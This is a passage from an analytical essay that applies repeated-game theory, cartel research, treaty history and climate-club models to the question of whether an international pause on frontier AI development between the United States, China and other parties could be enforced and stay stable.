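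Trade or chip sanctions are less dangerous than a race, and a government can fit them to the size of the breach, but they may be too small to deter it. Suppose a violator is caught after one period, goes back to complying and faces sanctions for one period. At δ = 0.9, those sanctions must reduce its payoff by about 0.78 to cancel a gain of 0.7. That is roughly the whole cost of developing AI in Gan's example. The violator may also refuse to stop. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change how states rank the outcomes when their survival is at stake, and the same doubt applies to a trade penalty. Chip sanctions at least slow the violator's programme directly. But the US government already restricts chip sales to China, so it can only threaten to tighten the limits or offer to relax them.

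The third option is to threaten the project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, with cyberattacks at first and physical strikes on data centres if necessary. Such a reply could undo a head start without a race, but it has to come before the violator finishes its system, so the attacker may have to act on incomplete evidence. Katzke and Futerman think a threatened state might well risk attacking, because it could expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war. They add that a non-nuclear option may make an attack more likely, since a non-nuclear attack seems less likely to bring full retaliation.

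The choice to sabotage depends heavily on how likely the attacker thinks it is to start a war. Suppose that sabotage either restores the agreement, worth 2.5 to the attacker, or starts a war, worth −5. Sabotage is then better than racing, worth 1.0, only if the chance of war is below 20%. Two nuclear powers might disagree about whether the risk is that low.

| Reply | Credibility | Cost to the party that replies | Risk of escalation |
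|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Good if a race is better than falling behind, poor if a race looks ruinous | Development costs and a share of the added danger | High, because the race is hard to stop |
| Trade or chip sanctions | Good at first, weaker as exporters lose sales | Lost trade | Fairly low |
| Sabotage or attack | Moderate for a cyberattack that is hard to trace, doubtful for an airstrike | Small if it works, enormous if it leads to war | Highest |

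None of these replies fits every breach. Nobody would believe a threat to race permanently because a developer exceeded a compute cap by 2%. In Aarne and Petrie's model, as under grim trigger, the agreement collapses after any detected breach, but they note that real misconduct ranges from refusing an inspection to training a system in a secret data centre. Graded replies would be more believable for small breaches but might be too slow for a breakout.

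### The temptation to forgive

A permanent race has another weakness as a threat. Once it has begun, both governments get 1.0 per period when they could have 2.5, so the punishment hurts the victim of the breach as much as the violator. Both would have good reason to forgive the breach and resume cooperating, which economists call renegotiation. A violator that expects renegotiation has little to fear. If forgiveness is immediate, the violator gains 0.7 and loses nothing.

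The parties can return to the agreement after a breach and still deter violations, provided they race for long enough first. If they race for one period, the violator gains 0.7 and then loses 1.5, so a δ of 0.47 is enough to deter it. If the breach stayed hidden for four periods, three periods of racing would deter a violator with a δ of 0.9. But the victim also has to keep racing during that time, even though it would rather stop.

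A better punishment would compensate the victim. The violator could be required to hold back for one period while the victim develops freely, which would give the violator 0.6 and the victim 3.2. The victim would have no reason to forgive early, because it gets only 2.5 under the agreement. This punishment deters a breach if δ is at least 0.37. If δ is at least 0.21, the violator also prefers accepting the punishment to racing for a period and facing the same demand afterwards.

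With AI, though, a period of free development could give the victim a decisive lead, and a violator that feared this would not agree to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder response, in which the violator temporarily accepts more transparency and more intrusive inspections. They think an agreement can recover if the breach has not created too large an advantage. But discovering one secret data centre would make the other party wonder how many more there are, so returning to the original terms may not restore its confidence.

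### A long future and hard bargaining

The discussion so far has assumed a single agreement that the parties either keep or break. Fearon argues that this leaves out half of the problem. Governments can almost always write a treaty in several ways, all better for everyone than no treaty, and they disagree about which is best. They also have reason to hide how little they would accept. Fearon therefore models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over terms, each free to hold out for a better offer, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreed terms.

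A long future helps in the second phase, for the reasons above, but it can hurt in the first, because the parties have more reason to fight over terms that will last longer.

Suppose that one treaty gives A 2.7 per period and B 2.3, and another reverses these payoffs. B can accept its worse treaty now or hold out for one period, getting 1.0 from the race in the meantime. B loses 1.3 by holding out but may gain an extra 0.4 in every later period. At δ = 0.5, those later gains are worth only 0.4, so B signs. At δ = 0.9, they are worth 3.6, and B should hold out if it sees more than a 36% chance that A will give way. If A reasons the same way, both hold out and race while they negotiate. Compliance is also harder to enforce on the party with the worse deal, which needs a δ of at least 0.41 to comply, compared with 0.23 for the party that gets 2.7.

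Fearon suggests that this bargaining problem explains the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the older theory that a long future simply favours cooperation. The problem could be severe for AI. The United States and China would have to agree on the level at which to freeze capability, which chips to count and how much to show inspectors, and a freeze might lock in the leader's advantage for years. The leader may also want something in return for stopping. Under Aarne and Petrie's payoffs, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from a race and only 1 from an equal agreement, so the other side would have to offer it better terms. A short agreement leaves less to bargain over, but it is also harder to enforce because each side has less future cooperation to lose by defecting.

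### What high compliance shows

Governments keep most of their treaties even though enforcement is difficult. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to comply, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, limited capacity or slow adjustment. On this view, clarifying the rules and helping states that fall behind does more good than punishing them.

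Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and that states have achieved it with little attention to enforcement, but they reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They argue that governments often sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, and such treaties need no punishment. A treaty that required a real sacrifice would tempt governments to break it, and governments that doubted they could enforce it might never have signed, so the record of compliance leaves out the hardest cases.

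Every developer would comply with a cap on training compute set at twice what any of them can afford. Similarly, Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military operations. Both armed forces would probably have done so anyway, so years of compliance would be little evidence of whether a pause could hold. Downs and colleagues are the better guide to a pause that stops developers from doing what they most want to do, but Chayes and Chayes have a point about smaller disputes. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the computing power used to generate training data counts towards a cap, and it would be foolish to start a race over that.

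### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people behave as the theory of repeated games predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. To imitate a game with no known end, the experimenters used a random draw after each round to determine whether the same pair would play another. The probability of another round corresponds to δ. After each game, participants started a new one, usually with a different partner.

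Dal Bó and Fréchette first sorted the games by the condition derived above, that δ is at least (T − C)/(T − R). They then used a stricter test, which economists call risk dominance. A game passes if cooperating is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect every time. This needs a δ of at least (T − C + R − S)/(T − S). The table gives the share of participants who cooperated in the first round of a game:

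| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ high enough | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Fails the stricter test | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Passes the stricter test | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The theory correctly predicts where cooperation fails but is much less reliable about where it succeeds, since about half of the participants defected even when the first condition held.

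S, which is not part of the first condition, is a large part of the explanation. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure payoffs in units of C − R, the gain from cooperating together. In one experiment, with a δ of 0.875, a player gained a third of a unit by defecting against a cooperator and lost a third of a unit by cooperating against a defector. By the seventh game, 86% cooperated in the first round. In another experiment with the same δ, the gain was half a unit but the loss was 3.5 units, and only about a third cooperated, although the game passed both tests. With Gan's values, the first condition requires a δ of 0.32 and the stricter test 0.42. If S, the value to a government of being left behind, were −5 instead of 0.6, the first condition would still require 0.32, but the stricter test would require 0.82. A government that fears being left behind may therefore need a δ far above the first condition's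 minimum before it cooperates.

The prospect of another round also affects cooperation more as players gain experience. Raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increases predicted cooperation by only 13 percentage points in the first game, but by 61 points in the fifteenth. Governments negotiating a pause would not get fourteen practice games with other partners, so the first game, where the effect is weak, is probably the closest comparison.

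The experiments are also relevant to agreements with expiry dates. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games of uncertain length than in games with the same average length and a known last round. In games with a known end, cooperation tends to collapse as the end approaches. But a later study of contributions to a public good found no overall difference between the two kinds of game.

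Most participants used one of three simple strategies: always defecting, grim trigger (cooperating until the other player defects, then always defecting), or tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move). Tit-for-tat forgives a violator as soon as it complies again. In theory its threat is not fully credible, because a player can sometimes do better by not retaliating, but many people used it anyway. However, their partners could never gain a lead large enough to make retaliation impossible.

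## Whether fewer parties make cooperation easier

Most of the games discussed so far have two players. An AI agreement would have two parties if only the American and Chinese governments signed it, but at least eight if the developers signed for themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules for the most capable AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three firms, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield counts this concentration as an advantage, though a smaller one if developers learn to train the most capable systems with much less computing power. Whether it is an advantage depends on what each party gains from restraint and from cheating.

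### Olson's argument for small groups

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that large groups usually fail to provide themselves with a public good even when every member wants it, while small groups often succeed. His argument has three premises, and each can be true without the others.

Mancur Olson gave three reasons why small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. The first is that each member gets a larger share of the benefit. If three farmers drain a shared swamp, each gets a third of the gain from his own digging, but one farmer among 300 gets almost none of it. The second is that members of a small group notice who is not contributing. Finally, he thought small groups were easier to organise. Two parties have only one relationship to manage, while ten have 45 between pairs of members.

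The premise that each member of a smaller group gets a larger share of the benefit is the weakest for AI. Lower global risk is a public good that sharing does not use up, so adding parties does not dilute the benefit. The effect of group size also depends on whether each further step of effort costs more than the last. Suppose it does, with an effort of e costing a member e²/2, and the member gets a share s of what its effort produces. Its best choice is then e = s. If n members split the benefit equally, s is 1/n, and their total effort is 1 however many they are. If even part of the benefit reaches everyone undivided, the larger group does more in total. Safety testing may have rising costs of this kind, since the first tests are usually cheap and later ones expensive.

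Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from the public good that it would provide the good alone. If a party gives up 1 by holding back, and its restraint is worth 0.5 to most parties but 1.2 to the largest, then the largest party will hold back whatever the others do. The others can benefit without holding back themselves.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this idea to military alliances with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence on its own and Little Atlantis 4. If both bought the same amounts as allies, they would have 14 units, and the last few would be worth less to either of them than they cost. Big Atlantis therefore cuts back until the total is 10. Little Atlantis, which would not have paid for more than 4, then buys nothing, so Big Atlantis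 ends up buying all 10. In a fuller version of the model, Little Atlantis spends part of its gain from free protection on defence, but it still pays less than its share. The two allies also buy less defence than would be best for them jointly.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction that larger allies spend a greater share of their national product on defence, using the 14 NATO members with armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This is thin evidence, because the correlation falls to 0.36 without the United States and rises to 0.73 without Portugal. Portugal had one of the smallest economies but spent 7.7%, partly to suppress an independence movement in Angola. That is consistent with the theory, which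 allows that a country will pay for forces that serve its own purposes.

A large member might try to make the small ones contribute more by threatening to stop its own contributions. Olson and Zeckhauser thought such threats were weak, because the large member values the alliance most and would gain little from a small ally's extra contribution. Zeckhauser later saw the same pattern in the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia had to make disproportionately deep production cuts to keep the price up.

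In AI too, a privileged member such as the US government might find it worthwhile to pay for most of an inspectorate, or for safety research that everyone can use. But it cannot pause on behalf of a Chinese developer. Even one small developer that ignores a pause might cause the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent, whereas Luxembourg's low spending hardly weakened NATO.

### How the threshold changes with the number of parties

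Suppose that n parties choose in every period between restraint and racing. Restraint costs a party k and gives a benefit of b to every party, itself included. All of them follow grim trigger and discover a defection after one period, and a race gives everyone 0. Then C is nb − k, T is (n − 1)b and R is 0. The condition for two parties in the previous section becomes

δ ≥ (k − b)/((n − 1)b).

(The formula needs b to be below k, since otherwise restraint pays by itself, and nb to be above k, since otherwise the agreement is not worth having.) Let k be 1. The effect of adding parties then depends on what happens to b:

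| Parties | Restraint gives 0.5 to every party | Restraint gives 1.5 in total, split equally | A defector can seize the whole prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No gain from agreeing | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

When b stays at 0.5, a defector gains 0.5 however many parties there are. But it has more to lose in a larger group, because the agreement is worth 0.5 per period to each party in a group of three and 1.5 in a group of five. Cooperation therefore needs less patience as the group grows. If a total of 1.5 is instead split among the parties, the agreement is worth 0.5 per period to each party at any group size, but the gain from defecting rises from 0.25 with two parties to 0.70 with five.

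The last column comes from the standard cartel model, which Levenstein and Suslow (2006) set out in *What Determines Cartel Success?* Each of n firms gets 1/n of the monopoly profit, but a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of it for one period, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n.

An agreement to test systems before release, to ensure they cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, fits the 0.5 column best because every developer that complies removes a danger to everyone. A cap on new data centres fits the split-benefit case to the extent that developers want it to keep chips and electricity cheap, since one developer's restraint frees a fixed amount of both for the others to divide. A pause on AI that could do its developer's research is closest to the last column, because whoever breaks it alone may win the whole lead. If that lead is decisive, even 1 − 1/n is too low, because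 the formula assumes that the others can take the lead back after one period.

Real rules mix these cases. A compute cap reduces a shared danger and also stops each developer from trying to win the prize, so adding a party to the cap makes everyone safer but also adds one more party that could cheat. The effect of having fewer parties also depends on why there are fewer. A merger between two developers reduces the number that could break out, while leaving a capable developer out of the treaty keeps that number the same and leaves that developer with no commitments.

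### What a small group loses

A large group can need less patience to cooperate than a small one but more confidence in the other parties, because one defector ends cooperation for everyone and each party therefore has to rely on all the others. In an example with b at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, a party thinks that each of the others has the same independent chance of following grim trigger and will otherwise race from the start. With two others, the party should comply if that chance is at least 33%. The minimum rises to 44% with four others and 62% with nine.

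However, one defection does more harm in a small group. With three parties and b at 0.5, a single defector cuts what each of the other two gets from 0.5 to zero. With ten parties, the nine that still comply each get 3.5 instead of 4. But the threat to retaliate is more credible with three parties, because the two victims lose nothing by racing in reply. The nine would each give up 3.5 per period to punish one defector, and they might well decide to overlook the defection. The threshold of 0.11 for ten parties therefore depends on a threat they may not carry out.

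Milder penalties, such as sanctions, are easier for a large group to afford because its members can split the cost. If sanctions cost 6 to impose, two punishers pay 3 each and nine pay 0.67 each. In an agreement between two governments, the victim bears the whole cost. But punishment is also a public good, so each of the nine would prefer that the other eight give up the trade. Leaving the punishment to others is harder in a small group, even though each member's share of the cost is larger.

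Small groups have a clearer advantage in noticing that someone has cheated. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are the main threat to a cartel, and that sellers who cannot see each other's prices can still infer a cut from the customers they lose. Suppose a cheat takes 120 customers a month from its rivals, and chance alone moves each rival's sales up or down by about 30. A single rival would lose all 120 and almost certainly notice. If there were four rivals, each would lose 30, which it could mistake for an ordinary bad month. If the four added up their figures, they would find a loss of 120, while chance typically moves their total by about 60, so sharing information makes up for part of the disadvantage.

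Stigler's argument applies only partly to AI, because a secret training run takes no customers from rivals until the developer sells the result. To detect it earlier, rivals would have to monitor the developer's purchases of chips and electricity and its hiring of engineers. Unexplained purchases should stand out more when there are only a few large buyers.

### Four are few, or four are many

The economist Reinhard Selten's 1973 paper *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* gives a precise limit on the size of a small group. In its model, identical firms sell the same product, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm first decides whether to join talks on a cartel, without knowing what the others will decide. Firms that join can agree on binding limits to their output. Then all the firms choose how much to produce.

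If all n firms join the cartel, they split the monopoly profit of 1/4 (in Selten's units), so each gets 1/(4n). A firm that stays out while the others restrict their output can earn 1/16. With four firms, a member's share is also 1/16, so no firm gains by staying out. With five, the share is only 1/20, so a firm earns more by staying out. In Selten's solution, two, three or four firms always form a cartel, but five do so 22% of the time and six only about 1%.

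The break falls at five because Selten assumed linear costs and demand, and he expected it to fall elsewhere under other assumptions. Firms in his model cannot exceed the limits they agree to, so the model covers the temptation to stay out of an agreement but not cheating within one.

In experiments without binding limits, cooperation broke down at a smaller number of parties. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments of this type and ran new ones with two to five firms, each played by a participant who chose how much to produce. They found some collusion with two firms. Three firms tended to produce at the Nash equilibrium level, which is the output predicted when each firm pursues its own profit. Four or five firms never colluded, and their output was usually at or above that level.

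Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested whether groups of four would learn to collude if they had more time, by extending the game to 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly learned to collude, as in an earlier study, but no group of four became permanently collusive. Some other studies are less clear. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, one of them found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant among participants who were managers. Several of the results come from games in which the players could not talk, whereas governments can negotiate for as long as they like. The experiments therefore suggest that four or five rivals will not start cooperating on their own, but they are weaker evidence that negotiators cannot arrange it.

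In these markets, each new firm makes everyone's share smaller. Economists can add players to public goods experiments without shrinking anyone's share. In 1988, R. Mark Isaac and James Walker compared groups of four and ten. Each participant divided tokens between a private account and a group account that paid every member a fixed return. When a token in the group account returned 0.30 to each member, the groups of ten contributed more than the groups of four. At 0.75, group size made little difference. Contributions fell when enlarging the group also lowered each member's return. In later experiments with Arlington Williams, groups of 40 and 100 did at least as well as small ones. On this evidence, adding players does little by itself to reduce cooperation, and most of the decline comes from the smaller shares and stronger temptation to defect that often accompany larger groups.

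### How long cartels last

Cartels offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Their members have real money at stake and usually cannot ask a court to enforce the deal. In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, the typical cartel lasted five or six years, though many broke up within a year and others lasted for decades. Many of these cases come from prosecutors' files, so the sample is not random, and nobody knows how long undiscovered cartels survive.

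Cheating destroyed some cartels, but less often than Stigler's argument suggests. Cartels failed most often because new firms entered the industry or members disagreed over terms, especially when conditions changed. They operated more easily in industries with few firms, but many also succeeded in industries with a lot of firms. The latter almost always relied on an industry association, which could do some of the organising and monitoring that a small group manages without help. For AI, a permanent inspectorate might therefore matter more than reducing the number of parties from eight to four.

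Cooperation also depends on which parties are in the group. Levenstein and Suslow describe research on "maverick" firms, which are less willing than others to collude. If a more cooperative rival buys the maverick, collusion becomes easier, mainly because the maverick is gone rather than because there is one firm fewer. A large member can help by absorbing shocks and punishing cheats, as some economists think Saudi Arabia has done in OPEC. But if the large member cheats, the others may find it hard to discipline. An AI agreement would have two such members, the United States and China.

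Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. Zhou, in *Evaluating Leniency*, reports that the sample's 1990s cartels lasted eight years on average. About a third of the 81 had a scheme to compensate members whose sales differed from their allotments, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may have caused the collapse, or the cartels may have retaliated because they were already in trouble. Cartels were also less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy, as repeated-game theory predicts when a party cares little about the future.

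A compensation scheme for a compute cap might require a developer that exceeded its allowance one year to give up the same amount the next. That could settle small overruns without a race, but it would not help against a breakout. Cartels face no real equivalent to a breakout, because firms can normally still respond to a partner that undercuts them.

### Five naval powers

The nearest precedent among great powers is the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty between Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, which stopped a race to build battleships. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the treaty became possible only when the British government could no longer afford the race and the American government had little need for more ships. There were also few naval powers during the years when they failed to agree.

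The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. It did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller, so the powers competed in building those instead. The limits on the biggest ships still lasted more than a decade, partly because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, and because no single ship could give its owner a decisive lead. A pause in AI development would probably have none of these advantages.

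Japan withdrew from the treaty openly rather than breaching it in secret. Many Japanese naval officers resented a limit set at 60% of the British and American level. In 1934 the Japanese government demanded equality, failed to get it, and in December gave the required two years' notice. Notice from one power ended the treaty for all five, so Japan's leaders knew that the limits on their rivals would disappear too. They withdrew anyway, presumably because they preferred an open race to permanent inferiority. The threat of a race deters a party from withdrawing only if it expects to do worse in a race than under the limits.

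In March 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed a successor treaty that restricted the size of new warships but not how many each country could build. It had fewer parties than the previous treaty, but without Japan the three countries could not safely promise each other much.

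## Staying outside the agreement

Japan at least joined the naval treaty before leaving it. A state can also free-ride by never signing at all.

### How large a voluntary group can get

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving it and no outsider would gain by joining. The term covers only the decision to take part, not whether members then follow the rules. Economists first used the idea for cartels, and Barrett applied it to environmental treaties. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) sets out the simplest version of his argument.

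In the earlier game, restraint lowers a country's own payoff by k and raises every country's payoff by a smaller amount, b. In a group of s members, each member gets sb − k and each outsider gets sb. An outsider that joined would lose k and gain only b, so none wants to join. For the same reason, every member would prefer to leave if the others carried on without it. A member stays only if its exit would end the agreement, which happens when the remaining members would do better to give up. The stable group is therefore the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would without an agreement, and its size is the smallest whole number that is at least k/b.

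If k is 1 and b is 0.4, then k/b is 2.5 and the stable group has three members. Each member gets 0.2 and each outsider gets 1.2. If one member left, the other two would each get −0.2 by carrying on, so they would stop too, and everyone would get 0. The group stays at three however many countries are outside, so its share of the gains from full cooperation shrinks as the total number of countries grows. Three members produce 30% of those gains among ten countries and 3% among 100.

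Larger groups can be stable, but mostly when there is little to gain from cooperating. When b is 0.13, eight of the ten countries take part, but full cooperation would be worth only 0.3 to each country instead of 3.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, uses two models, one of them a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate after a breach. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds that stable groups have only two or three countries, even if countries can choose how far to cut their emissions. In his model, each new member raises the effort expected of everyone in the group, which makes leaving more attractive.

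These results assume that countries are identical, that members always comply, and that nobody rewards joining or penalises staying out. Later research found larger stable groups among countries that differ widely, especially if those that gain most can compensate the others. The argument also depends on each member believing that the rest would abandon the agreement if it left. Two great powers that had already built an inspectorate might well keep it running without the third, which would then have a strong reason to leave.

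Paying for enforcement can make the stable group larger. If each member also contributes 0.3 towards inspectors, membership costs 1.3 and the stable group grows from three to four, because three members no longer gain enough to make the agreement worthwhile. McEvoy and Stranlund show that costly enforcement generally leads to fewer but larger agreements.

A stable group of two or three countries would be a poor result for the climate, since the others would go on emitting. It looks better for AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Whether it would be good enough depends on how long they stay ahead once they stop advancing.

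### What outsiders could do to a small AI agreement

The value of a country's restraint in an AI pause depends on how far behind the next developer is, whereas Barrett's simple model treats every country's restraint as equally valuable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, thought that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement against anyone else, would likely leave the next closest developer with a couple of years' work to catch up. On those figures, China's participation adds roughly a year and a half, and a third country's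 would add only the time by which it leads the fourth.

The estimates date from 2025, and China may have come closer since. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times after the September 2026 summit argued that Chinese developers seemed to be narrowing the gap. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers, American models' share of traffic fell from around 70% to nearer 30% in a year. One reason is price. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for V4 Flash, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5. The traffic figures show that many customers find Chinese models good enough, but not that Chinese developers could soon take the lead. They measure popularity among one service's users rather than capability, and American developers still dominate the expensive end of the market.

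Outsiders could build on existing models. Some developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but they estimate that training two models with published weights, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times that many. An outsider could therefore start with models trained with more computation than members would be allowed to use for new ones. Outsiders could also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

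Much of this helps an outsider catch up to where the members stopped. Going further is harder because a paused leader produces nothing new to copy. In Gan's simulation, the follower had this difficulty after it overtook the leader. Nobody knows how far today's best systems are from superintelligence, so it is unclear how much further an outsider would have to go.

Non-members can weaken an agreement well before they catch up in AI. In a post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI's technical governance team notes that a member could secretly move forbidden research to a non-member's territory, where inspectors couldn't see it. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so even a handful moving abroad could make a large difference. Non-members' companies could also undercut members' companies that pay for safety measures. The undercut companies would then lobby their own governments to stay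 out of the agreement or leave it.

When a large country stays out of an agreement, the remaining members can win easier terms. After the US government announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Canada and Japan demanded a more generous count of the carbon absorbed by their land and forests, according to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. They got it, which kept both countries in the treaty but weakened their obligations. Canada's emissions were still about 30% above its target in 2005.

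### Penalties for staying out

With k at 1 and b at 0.4, joining a group that would survive anyway leaves a country 0.6 worse off. A penalty on outsiders of more than 0.6 would therefore make every country want to join, but a small group may be unable to impose one. If each member's tariffs lower an outsider's payoff by 0.1, a club of three can impose a penalty of only 0.3 and will not grow. The penalty passes 0.6 only when the club has seven members, after which the remaining countries should follow quickly.

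Nordhaus studied such penalties with a model of the world economy divided into 15 regions. Members of his climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried four carbon prices, each with tariffs from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of 2% or 3% was enough for full cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff secured over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, so few regions joined at $100 that the average carbon price was lower than with the $50 minimum.

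In Nordhaus's model, if the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries are already members, joining without any tariff would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. A 4% tariff on non-members makes joining about $52 billion more attractive, because the United States would avoid the tariff and could charge it to countries still outside, so the net gain from joining becomes $44 billion. Members also have good reason to carry out the threat, since a country in the model profits from imposing a small tariff on others.

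The approach fails at $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty from the tariff stays the same. This counts against using tariffs to enforce a pause, which would require developers to stop their most valuable work altogether. By comparison, full participation in the climate agreement would cut emissions by 18% at $25, 36% at $50 and 72% at $100. A tariff of a few per cent might bring a country into an agreement on testing, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that hopes to control the most powerful technology in the world to accept a pause.

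Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He proposes amending international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and warns that the scheme could damage an open trading system that took decades to build. Barrett doubts that harsh trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used a narrower penalty. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the ban later covered some products containing them. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers for these goods, and it had fewer outsiders left to trade with as more countries joined. Eventually every country joined. But substitutes for the chemicals were becoming available, so the treaty required less of its members than a pause would. Some traders also evaded the restrictions,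 and McEvoy and Stranlund mention that customs officers frequently seized banned chemicals.

For AI, the closest equivalents are a ban on selling chips to non-members and a ban on buying AI services from them. Barrett distinguishes between trade restrictions that only stop outsiders from taking members' business and those meant to force outsiders to join. Banning imported AI services protects members' business well, because their companies no longer face cheaper rivals at home. It works poorly as a way to force an outsider to join if that outsider has a large market of its own, as China does.

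### Benefits reserved for members

Members could offer something that only members get, instead of punishing outsiders. They can withhold computing power from a country that did not sign, but they cannot withhold a lower risk of catastrophe. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use the economists' term "club good" for something that many can share without using it up but that its owners can keep from others, such as a satellite network. A capable medical AI system would fit this description fairly well. Chips would not, because two countries cannot use the same chip at the same time, so each new member makes the offer more expensive.

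MIRI's team suggests giving members access to the group's computing centres for socially useful work, with inspectors monitoring their use. Wealthier members would also help poorer ones with technical advice and part of the costs. With the payoffs above, a country that values this package at more than 0.6 gains by joining, even if the group would survive without it.

This should work best on countries with little computing power of their own, which are also the least able to break out. The offer is worth much less to a state with its own chip industry. A second problem with unsupervised chips is that a member can keep them after leaving and be better equipped for a race than before. Access to a computing centre in another country is safer in this respect, since the owner can switch it off.

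Safety research is a poor benefit to reserve for members, because if an outsider's system could harm everyone, members want the outsider to know how to control it. Yet Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes AI more capable, so sharing it freely may speed up a rival. Members would have to decide case by case which danger is greater.

### Sharing technology with a laggard

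A leader could pay a laggard to hold back. A single payment is useless, because the laggard can take the money and keep developing AI. Regular payments may also fail, because the laggard falls further behind while it waits, and once it can no longer catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposes knowledge as the incentive instead. In its model, two states decide in each period whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state knew before may be transformative AI, which ends the contest, gives the winner a benefit in every later period and imposes a cost on the loser. Ordinary discoveries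 are useful too. The states split the benefit of what both know, and the leader keeps all the benefit of what it alone knows.

Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them never changes. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader no longer risks losing the race, and it avoids the accidents that the laggard would have caused. The laggard receives tested technology without paying for research. Because the laggard never falls further behind, its threat to resume the race stays credible, so the leader has to keep sharing.

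In one of their examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. The laggard's chance of winning an open race, in the middle column, follows from these figures:

| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | What happens to the deal |
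|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | The laggard prefers to race |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Both keep the deal |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | The leader prefers to stop sharing |

The leader and the laggard both prefer the deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and if it is three behind, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

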